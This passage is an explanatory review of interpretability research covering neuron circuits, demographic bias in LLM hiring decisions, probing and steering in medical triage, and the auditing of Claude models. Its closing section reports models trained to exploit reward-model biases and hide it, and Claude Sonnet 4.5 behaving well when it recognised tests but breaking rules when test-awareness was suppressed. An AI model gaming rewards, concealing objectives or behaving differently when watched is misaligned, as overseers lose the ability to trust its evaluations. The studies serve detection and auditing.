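The first piece uses only the sum of the two inputs, and the second uses only their difference. For the input (1, 1), the second piece contributes nothing, and for (1, −1), the first contributes nothing. Each row belongs to one neuron, so both neurons take part in both operations. Someone who studied the neurons separately could miss this simple structure.

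Parameter decomposition has produced some indirect support for using neurons as units of analysis in language models. Linsefors points out that VPD, Goodfire's version of the method, found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there were neurons. If the MLPs were performing many more operations than they had neurons, we would expect more active pieces than neurons.

A more drastic option is to train a model that is easier to read. In a *weight-sparse transformer*, most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections for researchers to follow. OpenAI's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* takes this approach, and the interpretability website Neuronpedia features it among its tools. However, this approach requires a new model, and an employer or a hospital needs an explanation of the one it already uses.

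### Tracing circuits through neurons

If neurons are readable, researchers can trace a circuit without training a transcoder first. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced circuits this way, using gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on the output. About 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or plural verb to match the subject. That is far fewer than inneratom-ai counted, because these neurons account for one choice rather than everything the model does with a token.

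The study also traced a two-step task, naming the capital of a city's state. For Dallas, the model has to get from the city to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Small sets of neurons corresponded to steps like these, including one set that mapped a city to its state, and steering them changed the answer. Lindsey and colleagues had studied the same task with attribution graphs.

Reading single neurons and training transcoders may often reveal the same features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many features in 13 public transcoders closely matched a single neuron, both in what they read and what they wrote. These made up a substantial fraction of the active features in late layers. Transcoders were better at reconstructing the MLP's output and finding fine-grained concepts. But a network that kept only its most important neurons was a more faithful replacement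 for the original than one with transcoders, and faithfulness matters more for recovering an algorithm.

Working with neurons removes the error nodes that attribution graphs need for what a transcoder fails to reproduce, and the risk of finding a memorised shortcut that exists only in the transcoder. But analysing MLP neurons does not show why attention heads attend to particular tokens. The neurons also affect one another through the residual stream, where superposition is more likely, so a large weight between two of them could be interference.

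Readable neurons would also make it easier to see how a model combines features. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 for a gap in employment, another does the same for a missing licence, and a later neuron adds the two and promotes "No". If the later neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(\text{gap} + \text{licence} - 0.5)$, either problem is enough to activate it. If only the threshold changes, so that it computes $\text{ReLU}(\text{gap} + \text{licence} - 1.5)$, both problems must be present to activate it.

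In a real model, hundreds of neurons may contribute to the decision, and researchers would have to work out how they all interact. That step is still missing even for arithmetic in Llama3-8B, where Nikankin and colleagues matched most of the important neurons to simple rules.

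## Race and gender in hiring decisions

Recruitment companies and platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed already use language models to screen applicants. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such models treat applicants differently by race and gender, and whether changing the models' activations could prevent this. They looked for features and did not try to recover an algorithm.

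### Company details and a stricter standard

The researchers took 111 real CVs of IT workers and made copies that differed only in the name and pronouns, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. They told each model to act as a screening agent and answer "Yes" or "No" on whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to several paragraphs on fairness.

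Bias was measured as the difference in interview rates between matched copies of the same CVs. Suppose that, of 111 CVs, 15 get an interview only under a Black name and 3 only under a White name. The gap is $(15-3)/111$, or about 11 percentage points, although the name changed 18 decisions.

The instructions worked with short, simple prompts, and the four open models showed gaps of about 2 points or less. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. When these commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning first, the gaps disappeared, but they came back when the researchers also told the models to accept only candidates in the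 top 10%.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity statements in Meta's job description caused the gaps, but deleting them made little difference. Palantir's description of a job in Texas produced gaps in the same direction.

Realistic prompts may have produced gaps partly because they led to more borderline decisions. The four open models accepted 86 to 95% of candidates in the simple setting but 40 to 83% in the realistic one. Suppose a model always adds 0.5 to the logit of "Yes" for one group. A candidate for whom "Yes" otherwise leads "No" by 3 gets an interview regardless of group, but one for whom it trails by 0.2 gets an interview only if they belong to that group. A constant preference could therefore go unnoticed when the model accepts nearly everyone.

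### What the written reasoning left out

An employer might not catch such a bias by reading the model's reasons. Karvonen and Marks searched the commercial models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and neither check found any mention of race or gender.

A further test used Claude 4 Sonnet with extended reasoning, in a setting where it chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the candidate's name on 63 CVs, and its reasoning mentioned race or gender on none of them. In one pair, Claude noted the same engineering degree, long experience and two concerns, a military background and an untidy CV. It accepted Tamika Williams, deciding that her skills would transfer to a technology company, and rejected Todd Baker, deciding that he might not be in the top tier.

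Some of the 63 changes may have happened by chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) sent 9,450 requests twice to Jev, a commercial model built for automated decisions, and 135 of the answers changed. The gap across many CVs is good evidence that names affected Claude's decisions, but the contrast between Williams and Baker alone is not.

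### Affine concept editing

Since instructions had proved unreliable, Karvonen and Marks turned to *affine concept editing*, a form of ablation that moves activations to a midpoint between two groups instead of to zero. They applied it at every layer, in four steps:

1. Run the model on texts about people from two groups and average the activations for each group. Call the averages $r_+$ and $r_-$.
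2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number in the result by its standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how much that number normally varies. Rescale the result to length 1 to get the direction $u$.
3. Find the midpoint $b$ between the two averages' scores along $u$.
4. While the model reads a CV, shift every activation $h$ along $u$ until its score equals $b$.

In symbols,

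$$u = \frac{(r_+-r_-)/\sigma}{\lVert (r_+-r_-)/\sigma\rVert}, \qquad b = \frac{u\cdot r_+ + u\cdot r_-}{2}, \qquad h' = h-(u\cdot h-b)\,u.$$

The researchers did this for race and gender together, at every token. They found the directions using artificial scenarios from an earlier study of discrimination, so success on real CVs would show that the directions were not specific to one kind of text.

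For example, suppose activations have only two numbers, with averages of (7, 5) for men and (1, 1) for women, and that the standard deviations are 2 for the first number and 1 for the second. The difference between the averages is (6, 4), and dividing by the standard deviations gives (3, 4). This vector has length 5, so $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. The averages score 8.2 and 1.4 along $u$, and the midpoint is 4.8.

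Suppose a CV with a man's name produces the activation (7, 7). Its score is 9.8, which is 5 too high, so the edit subtracts $5u = (3, 4)$ and leaves (4, 3). If the same CV with a woman's name produces (1, −1), its score is −0.2, which is 5 too low. The edit adds (3, 4), which also gives (4, 3), so later layers receive the same activation for both names.

When Karvonen and Marks instead tried zero ablation on the Gemma 3 models, it damaged the models so badly that they no longer gave valid answers.

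The edit doesn't necessarily remove all information about gender. In the example, it moves the men's average to about (5.0, 2.3) and the women's to about (3.0, 3.7). Both now score 4.8 along $u$, but they are still different points, because dividing by the standard deviations tilted $u$ away from the line between the averages. A new probe could still separate the groups. Karvonen and Marks wanted to stop race and gender from influencing decisions, not to erase all the model's information about them.

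### Remaining bias and side effects

The edit usually reduced the gaps in the open models to under 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. Nguyen and Tan had earlier used distributed alignment search to try to remove racial bias from two smaller models, but they only halved it, and their correction transferred poorly to differently worded prompts. Similar methods have failed to correct models that miss medical emergencies, so success in hiring doesn't guarantee success in other tasks.

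Karvonen and Marks checked for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and by comparing how many candidates each model accepted.

| Model | Change in MMLU score (points) | Accepted before, realistic setting | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.48 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.11 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | −3.71 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

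In the simple setting, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes in the realistic setting mainly to the correction of bias, but this can't fully explain the rise of 13.5 points in Gemma 3 12B. The largest racial gap in any of these models was 11 points. Closing such a gap by raising everyone to the favoured group's rate would increase the average by only 5.5 points, and closing a gender gap of the same size would add another 5.5. The edit must therefore have also made this model more lenient in a way that bias correction doesn't explain. The average doesn't show which candidates benefited, which an employer would want to know.

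The strongest evidence that the race direction represents more than names comes from a test on anonymised CVs. The researchers added membership of a college's alumni network, using two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, and two mostly White ones, Georgetown and Emory. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, so deleting names would not have prevented the bias. A college can also suggest prestige or a region, but the edit greatly reduced this gap too, even though the race direction came from other texts.

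### How much race and gender count against qualifications

The edit shows that race and gender affected decisions, but not how much they counted compared with education or experience. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, estimated their relative weight from models' choices alone. They gave 29 models pairs of invented candidates for 177 occupations and had them choose one candidate from each pair. The candidates' qualifications differed at random, and each CV stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status.

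From 70,800 choices per model, the researchers estimated a weight $w_k$ for each characteristic $k$:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{choose } i)}{P(\text{choose } j)} = \sum_k w_k\,(x_{ik}-x_{jk}),$$

where $x_{ik}$ is candidate $i$'s value for that characteristic, such as years of education. In models with alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human norms, being female had a weight of 0.119. Since $e^{0.119} \approx 1.13$, this raises the odds of selection by 13%, about as much as one more year of education. Being Black raised the odds by 8%, and having a disability lowered them by 6%. Human employers in earlier field experiments had given Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41% fewer.

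These weights are averages. The formula's reported fit implies that it typically assigned a probability of about 61% to the choice a model made, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The researchers also found that the weights varied with the candidate's other characteristics. The models rewarded general skills more when the candidate was female, Black or disabled, and penalised the same groups more when a CV contained no work experience.

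To isolate the effect of alignment training, Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten models with their versions from before that training. The training increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152%. These percentages are large because the earlier versions barely responded to anything on a CV. The weights on qualifications also rose, by 235 to 352%, so relative to qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only moderately and the penalty for disability shrank.

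The researchers link the different treatment of disability to the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. In the safety part of this data, texts arguing for the equality of disabled people were 34% less common than texts arguing for gender equality and 40% less common than texts arguing for racial equality. This is a plausible cause, but confirming it would require training a model on different data.

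In Olmo 3, they also measured how far changing one candidate's stated gender, race or disability moved the activation at each layer towards choosing that candidate. Alignment training had barely changed this effect in early layers. In later layers, it had made the effect more positive for women and Black candidates and, eventually, slightly more negative for disabled candidates. This shows roughly where in the model the difference arises. But the measurement at the last layer is almost the same as the output, so it adds little to what the behaviour already shows, and the researchers did not identify the components that produce that behaviour.

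### A direction for expertise

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a feature that ought to matter in hiring. To find an "expertise" direction, they averaged a model's activations on sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences typical of beginners. They steered three small models with this direction on a version of Karvonen and Marks's task. The table shows the share of candidates each model accepted.

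| Model | Direction subtracted | No steering | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Steering clearly affects hiring decisions, but in Llama, rejected candidates often scored higher on expertise than accepted ones. The expertise direction can therefore change Llama's decisions without being what normally separates accepted candidates from rejected ones.

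Fuentes and Mueller argue that a model can have an internal demographic bias that its outputs do not reveal. Their evidence comes mainly from a different task, in which people asked work-related questions. When the person mentioned their race or income, the expertise score changed, but the reading level of the answers hardly varied with race. They claim a similar internal difference for the hiring task in the main text, but their detailed results show no significant difference by race or gender in either expertise scores or hiring rates.

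This does not contradict the gaps Karvonen and Marks found, because Fuentes and Mueller's prompts had no company details or top-10% rule. They also had only 111 CVs for each group, so each hiring rate was uncertain by 4 to 9 points and they could have missed a small gap. Wang, Shen and Thaler made every decision close by forcing a choice between two candidates, which may be why they found consistent preferences without a realistic company description. They found bias in the same direction as Karvonen and Marks did. Havinga also found a slight preference for women in five of six decision models, on questions that included loans and visas. Only Wang, Shen and Thaler tested disability, where the preference went the other way.

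### Explaining one refusal

The race and gender directions explain a pattern across many applicants, but not how a model combines a name with ten years of experience or why it rejected a particular person. In a preliminary attempt to get closer to the steps behind a decision, Karvonen and Marks traced the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits back to sparse autoencoder features. Models in which features for race or gender had more influence seemed to become more biased in realistic settings. But they tested only a few models, and their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail had inconsistent results.

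In the European Union, some rejected applicants have a legal right to an explanation of the decision in their own case. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the relevant text of the EU's AI Act. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Analysing CVs is one of the high-risk uses, as Euronews reported in *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025).

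Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether applicants can rely on it yet. The right it grants depends on such systems being classified as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the classification rules until 2 December 2027 but did not postpone Article 86. Systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

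An older right under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes a case in which an algorithm judged a woman too financially unreliable for a phone contract. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the "procedure and principles" that had actually produced the result. This is closer to asking for an algorithm than for a list of features. BEUC wants explanations under the AI Act to state which data the system used and how they led to the outcome.

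An employer could most easily explain a decision by providing the model's own written reasoning. This would be clear, but Claude's reasoning on the 63 CVs shows that such an explanation could leave out something that affected the decision. The employer could instead change one detail of the CV at a time and run the model several times on each version to rule out chance. For example, the logit of "Yes" might be 0.4 below that of "No" for a rejected applicant, 0.1 above it with a different name on the CV, and 0.8 above it with the original name and the missing licence added. Either change alone would have got the applicant an interview, so an honest explanation has to mention both the name and the licence. This test needs no access to the model's activations, but it can only find causes that the employer thinks of testing.

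## Missed emergencies in medical triage

In the hiring study, researchers improved a model's decisions by removing an improper influence. A model that overlooks a medical emergency has the opposite fault, because symptoms that should affect its advice don't. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers can correct such errors by intervening on the model's representations of the patient. They concluded that current methods correct a minority of errors at best, and that this may reflect a fundamental limit. The experiment has too many weaknesses to support the second conclusion.

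### The cases and the models

The researchers used 400 short messages and notes about patients. A doctor on the team wrote 200 of them, and 132 of these contained a hazard, such as an allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs. The other 200 were real messages from Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and only 12 contained a hazard. Three doctors judged every case.

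Each model received a prompt to assess whether the message contained a clinical hazard, recommend an action if it did, and offer reassurance if it did not. A program then searched the reply for phrases such as "call 911", "ambulance" and "call your doctor", and counted any reply with at least one such phrase as detecting a hazard.

Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct detected 65 of the 144 hazards and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 harmless cases. The second model, Steerling-8B, detected 51 hazards. Steerling is a *concept bottleneck* model, meaning its computation passes through a layer of 33,732 labelled concepts that users can turn up or down.

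Basu and colleagues also trained linear probes on Qwen's activations to distinguish hazards from harmless cases, and the best probe had an AUROC of 0.982. They compared this with the 45% of hazards that Qwen's answers detected, and reported a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions.

### Why 0.982 and 45% are on different scales

The 45% is Qwen's *sensitivity*, the share of hazards it detected. AUROC, the chance that a random hazard scores higher than a random harmless case, does not depend on the alarm threshold.

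For example, suppose a probe scores two hazardous cases at 0.4 and 0.3, and three harmless cases at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Both hazardous cases rank above all the harmless ones, so the AUROC is 1. But the sensitivity is 0% if the alarm goes off only above 0.5, and 100% if the threshold is 0.25. Conversely, a model that called every case hazardous would have a sensitivity of 100% but an AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing.

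The published figures allow fairer comparisons. The best probe classified 96.25% of the cases correctly, so it made 15 errors. Even if all 15 were misses, it would have detected 129 of the 144 hazards. One can also calculate an AUROC for Qwen's yes-or-no answers by counting ties as half.

| Measure | Probe | Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | at least 90% | 45% |

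The probe is better on every measure, but how much better depends on the measure and on how the program scored the replies.

### Replies that the keywords missed

The prompt gave "contact doctor" as an example of an action, but the keyword list did not include that phrase. The program would have scored a model that copied the example word for word as missing the hazard. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that it would have done the same for "contact the patient's healthcare provider". But it would have scored "there is no need to call 911" as a detection.

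With a refined list, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%, or from 65 hazards to 105. By the researchers' subtraction, the gap shrank from 53 points to 25. They argue that the original list did not bias the tests of the interventions, because they scored replies the same way before and after. But if the refined list only added detections, about 40 of the 79 misses that the interventions were supposed to correct were not misses. In those cases, an intervention could be scored as a success only by changing the reply's wording.

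The keywords were also a poor fit for some hazards. Of the 132 hazards that the doctor wrote, 37 concerned privacy or patients not taking their medicine as prescribed. A good answer to a privacy problem need not mention an ambulance. Steerling detected 8 of these 37 hazards (22%), about half its rate on the others.

Free text is difficult to score even when the scoring doesn't rely on keywords. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), language models sorted the replies of six leading models into four levels of urgency. The six models appeared to underrate half of the emergencies when they answered in free text. In every such case, the model had recommended seeing a doctor the same day, and the scorers had placed that advice in the category "within 24–48 hours".

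### What the interventions corrected and broke

Basu and colleagues tried four methods. In Steerling, they changed the activations of 20 concepts associated with each kind of hazard. In Qwen, they clamped 20 entries of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to their average activations on the hazards that Qwen had detected.

The other two methods both used difference-of-means steering. The researchers computed the direction from Qwen's average activation on the missed hazards to its average on the detected ones, rescaled it to length 1, and added it at a chosen strength. They called this "activation patching" at layer 22 and "truthfulness separator vector" steering at layer 23, although neither method copies an activation from another run, as activation patching normally does.

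| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to high normal values | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen: hazard SAE entries clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: random SAE entries clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
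| Qwen: direction at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 23, strength 5 | not given | not given | +10 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |
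| Qwen: direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

The Steerling rows cover only the cases the doctor wrote. Changing the hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones. Switching them off should have made the model miss more hazards, but it corrected 17 misses. The concepts were only weakly active, with nearly the same average activation on detected hazards (0.053) as on missed ones (0.051), on a scale from 0 to 1.

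Steering Qwen worked better. With steering along the layer 23 direction at strength 5, the model detected 10 more hazards, while a random direction led it to detect 6 fewer, so the effect did not come merely from disturbing the model. The best result, 15 more hazards at strength 10, has no random control because the researchers ran out of computing time.

Even this gain is hard to interpret, because the table covers only the 144 hazards and not the 256 harmless cases. A vector that made Qwen tell everyone to call 911 would correct all 79 missed hazards without missing any that Qwen had already caught. The researchers also calculated the direction from the same hazards they tested it on, so it might do worse on new patients.

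### A sparse autoencoder that was hardly sparse

Clamping SAE entries changed none of the results. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the clamping, and they see this as a limitation of SAE steering in general, but a problem with their SAE is a more likely explanation.

Basu and colleagues trained their dictionary on 62,662 activations from the 400 cases, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 entries. About 1,455 entries (9%) were active on an average token. The SAEs for Qwen3-8B in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public collection from the Qwen team, have 65,536 entries and allow only 50 or 100 to be active at once. Nearly a quarter of the entries in Basu and colleagues' dictionary (3,695) were significantly associated with hazards, so its entries had probably not separated hazards from everything else.

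Clamping 20 of roughly 1,455 active entries to typical values may barely have changed the activations. A coding error that kept the intervention from reaching the model would also have produced only zeros. A random direction at layer 23 did change 14 of Qwen's answers. In one *Qwen-Scope* example, suppressing a single entry for Chinese stopped a Qwen3 model from mixing Chinese into an English answer.

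Basu and colleagues wrote that they trained their own SAE because no public one existed for this model, but other researchers had released several in 2025, each trained on 500 million activations.

### Whether Qwen recognised the hazards

The probe's high score does not show that Qwen had computed which patients were in danger. The AUROC was already 0.96 at layer 0, the earliest layer Basu and colleagues measured, where a model has done little processing. They averaged the activations over all the tokens, and at such an early layer this average mostly reflects which words a message contains. As *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) points out, a representation cannot hold more information about a property than the input does. Finding out what the model added requires comparing the probe with a classifier trained on the words alone, which Basu and colleagues did not do.

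The probe could also have scored well by distinguishing the doctor's written cases from the real messages. Two-thirds of the doctor's cases contained hazards, compared with 6% of the real messages, so a probe that recognised only the doctor's writing style would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Testing the probe on the real messages alone could help rule this out, but the results would be very uncertain because those messages contained only 12 hazards. Qwen's answers detected 3 of the 12, which is compatible with a true detection rate of 7 to 59%.

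The probe also had an advantage over Qwen because it learned from hundreds of labelled cases what the doctors counted as a hazard, including privacy problems and missed prescriptions. Qwen had only a short prompt that mentioned neither. In some of the cases it "missed", Qwen may have identified the situation correctly but applied a different standard for what counts as a hazard.

### Where the information stops having an effect

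Even if Qwen recognises that a patient is taking two drugs that are dangerous together, it still has to judge how serious this is, choose an action and put it into words. The information could fail to reach the token where the reply begins, or it could reach that token but be outweighed by the instruction to reassure. A probe on the patient's message would give the same score in both cases, but the remedies would be different. To tell the cases apart, researchers need to know the algorithm that leads from recognising the hazard to writing the advice. None of the four methods was used to recover its steps.

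Basu and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which converts the residual stream at each layer into logits. They applied it to the last token of the prompt and looked for words such as "911" and "emergency". Even for hazards that Qwen went on to detect, these words ranked on average about 13,000th out of 152,064 tokens at the final layer. The researchers inferred that Qwen processes hazards through distributed representations. But the logits at the last token of the prompt predict only the first token of the reply. A reply that starts "This message describes" can still recommend an ambulance two sentences later, so the low rank is weak evidence about how Qwen handles hazards.

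Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked more directly for the point where medical information weakens. They gave 60 cases to two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3-8B, and asked the models to recommend one of four levels of care, from staying at home to going to an emergency department. The models answered either in free text or by choosing a letter.

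Probes on the case description predicted whether the case might need emergency care, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in both formats. At the last token before the answer letter, the AUROC was 0.87 in the smaller Gemma model, 0.84 in the larger one and 0.53, close to chance, in Qwen. Three SAE features for medical content were active on the description but inactive at this token. In the Gemma models, the features that responded most to the multiple-choice instructions accounted for over 91% of the direct contributions to the letters' logits.

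The smaller Gemma model, too, evidently had much of the information it needed but lost accuracy in the last step, when turning that information into a letter. It gave an acceptable answer in 72% of cases when answering in free text but only 55% when answering with a letter, often choosing "in a few weeks" when the patient should have seen a doctor within two days. When the researchers reassigned the letters among the four options, accuracy rose to 70%.

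This narrows the search but doesn't complete it. The probes read SAE activations at a single layer, and Qwen's SAE had a reconstruction error of about 34%, so the information may have been present in a form that the SAE missed. Attention heads in later layers could also have retrieved it from the description. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ablated or steered the features associated with the answer format in the smaller Gemma model, at most 2 of 60 answers changed. They plan to use activation patching next. Copying the last token's activation from a free-text run into a multiple-choice run, one layer at a time, could show at which layer the difference starts to affect the answer.

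A model's written reasoning can sometimes suggest that it recognized the correct action but did not choose it. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested decisions about cancer treatment. In 3 to 9% of items, depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it. These figures are an upper estimate of how often models failed to act on a correct conclusion, because a model may mention a step only to reject it.

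### Better dictionaries for medicine and law

Later studies in expert domains used public SAEs of much higher quality. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) used them to look for features for 17 broad categories of disease in eleven open models. They tested the features on 8,617 hospital discharge notes to which professional coders had assigned diagnoses. In the Qwen models, the best single feature for a category had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92.

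They then tested whether these categories affected the output. For each category, they built a direction from SAE features and added it while the model chose a diagnosis from a list. They selected the layer and strength on half of the notes and tested them on the other half. In Qwen3-8B, the probability of the correct answer rose from 0.38 to 0.44, and about two-thirds of this gain remained after they subtracted the effect of random directions. In two of the six Gemma models, no gain remained after the same subtraction.

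When three of the models wrote their own diagnoses, steering added only 1.1 to 2.3 correct diagnoses per hundred cases. The researchers steered each model towards the category they already knew to be correct. A hospital would have to guess the category, for example from the department treating the patient, and steering towards a wrong one made the answers worse.

Their most useful result for triage is that steering worked best in a band of later layers, although the category was about equally readable from the models' activations at almost every depth. In Qwen3-8B, the effect was 0.283 in that band, compared with 0.022 at other layers where the category was about equally readable. Basu and colleagues had chosen layer 23 because their probe worked best there, which was not a good reason to expect steering to work there.

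*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) studies 26 factors that lawyers use to compare trade secret disputes, such as whether the owner took security measures. In three small open models, probes on the full activations detected every factor with an AUROC of at least 0.998. The best single SAE feature averaged about 0.95, and five features together averaged about 0.99. Five random features scored 0.53 to 0.58, so the choice of features mattered.

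Unlike Basu and colleagues, Zhang and Ashley also trained a classifier that used only words and word pairs, and it too was almost perfect. A language model had generated the passages, and some shared whole phrases, such as "on a shared drive with no access controls". The results therefore show that the factors are easy to read from the activations, but not that the models represent anything about them beyond their usual wording.

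Zhang and Ashley did not intervene on the features, so they could not tell whether the models use them to reach legal conclusions. Some features also did not capture distinctions a lawyer would need. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best one for both "the information could be learned by reverse engineering" and "the defendant actually reverse-engineered it". Someone who saw that feature active would still have to read the case to learn what the defendant had done.

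## Investigating and monitoring Claude and Gemini

The studies of hiring and triage used open models because usually only the developer can read a commercial model's activations. Developers such as Anthropic and Google use this access to investigate what caused a model's behavior and to monitor what people ask it to do. Monitoring, unlike investigation, can be useful without identifying causes.

### A model with a hidden objective

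An investigation is hard to judge when nobody knows the right answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) therefore trained an objective into a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku and had four teams look for it.

The objective was to do whatever Claude expected *reward models* to score highly. These models score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers first trained Claude on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Some of the resulting habits were harmless, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but others were not, such as avoiding suggestions to see a doctor. To succeed, a team had to discover the objective that connected these habits.

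A list of the 47 habits would not show whether Claude would also exploit the other five biases. Someone who knew the objective would expect it to, and Marks and colleagues found that it did.

Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders (SAEs), searches of the training data and behavioural tests. Because they could also search the documents that described the biases, their success does not show what SAEs would have achieved alone.

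Later experiments, which used AI agents as auditors, came closer to separating the two. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in an earlier study succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own data, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without those documents. The first SAE may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating text. In their own tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an SAE trained on generic text. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias, and it did not reliably help the agents.

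Plain text search worked very well when the agents looked in the right place. Agents that could search only the first stage of training data found the Oxford study almost immediately. Agents that could search every stage did worse, because they assumed the problem came from the later stages and mostly searched there.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Before a model is released, nobody knows whether there is any misbehaviour to find, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in some of Anthropic's tests in 2025, but it often remarked that the situation looked like a test. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025).

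Anthropic's researchers looked for SAE features that had become more active during training on "honeypot" prompts, which tempt a model to misbehave. One of these features responded to fake or suspicious content, and the researchers suppressed such features during the tests. Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that they also steered with directions from contrasting prompts, such as one that described a scenario as fictional and one that described it as real. Suppressing the model's representation of being in a test raised its rate of misbehaviour to about 8%.

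Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives two examples. In one, Claude was competing to build the best content filter and normally refused to train it on user data marked "do not use". When researchers suppressed the feature for suspicious content, Claude used the data, while writing that this violated the rules. In the other, Claude managed a mine whose runoff was poisoning villages. It normally called the scenario a test and refused to take part. When researchers suppressed the feature, it kept production at full speed and described the villagers' illness as an acceptable trade-off.

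The experiment is good evidence that these representations affect behaviour, so a model that scores zero for misbehaviour in tests it recognises may behave worse elsewhere. But 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. A feature for suspicious content probably also helps the model notice fraud or a manager's improper request, and suppressing it could make the model less wary in general. In the content-filter example, the model could still recognise a broken rule, but its caution may have been weakened in other ways.

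Anthropic also tested whether the features explained the model's natural behaviour. The researchers collected 1,000 responses to 100 honeypot prompts from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance, so they explain little of why the model misbehaved in some responses and not others.

The researchers also did not work out the mechanism. Recognising a test might lead a model to hide its intentions, or it might remind the model of its ethical principles. Writing "this is a test" may also restrain the model more than the underlying representation does. Even with the features suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

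### Putting activations into words

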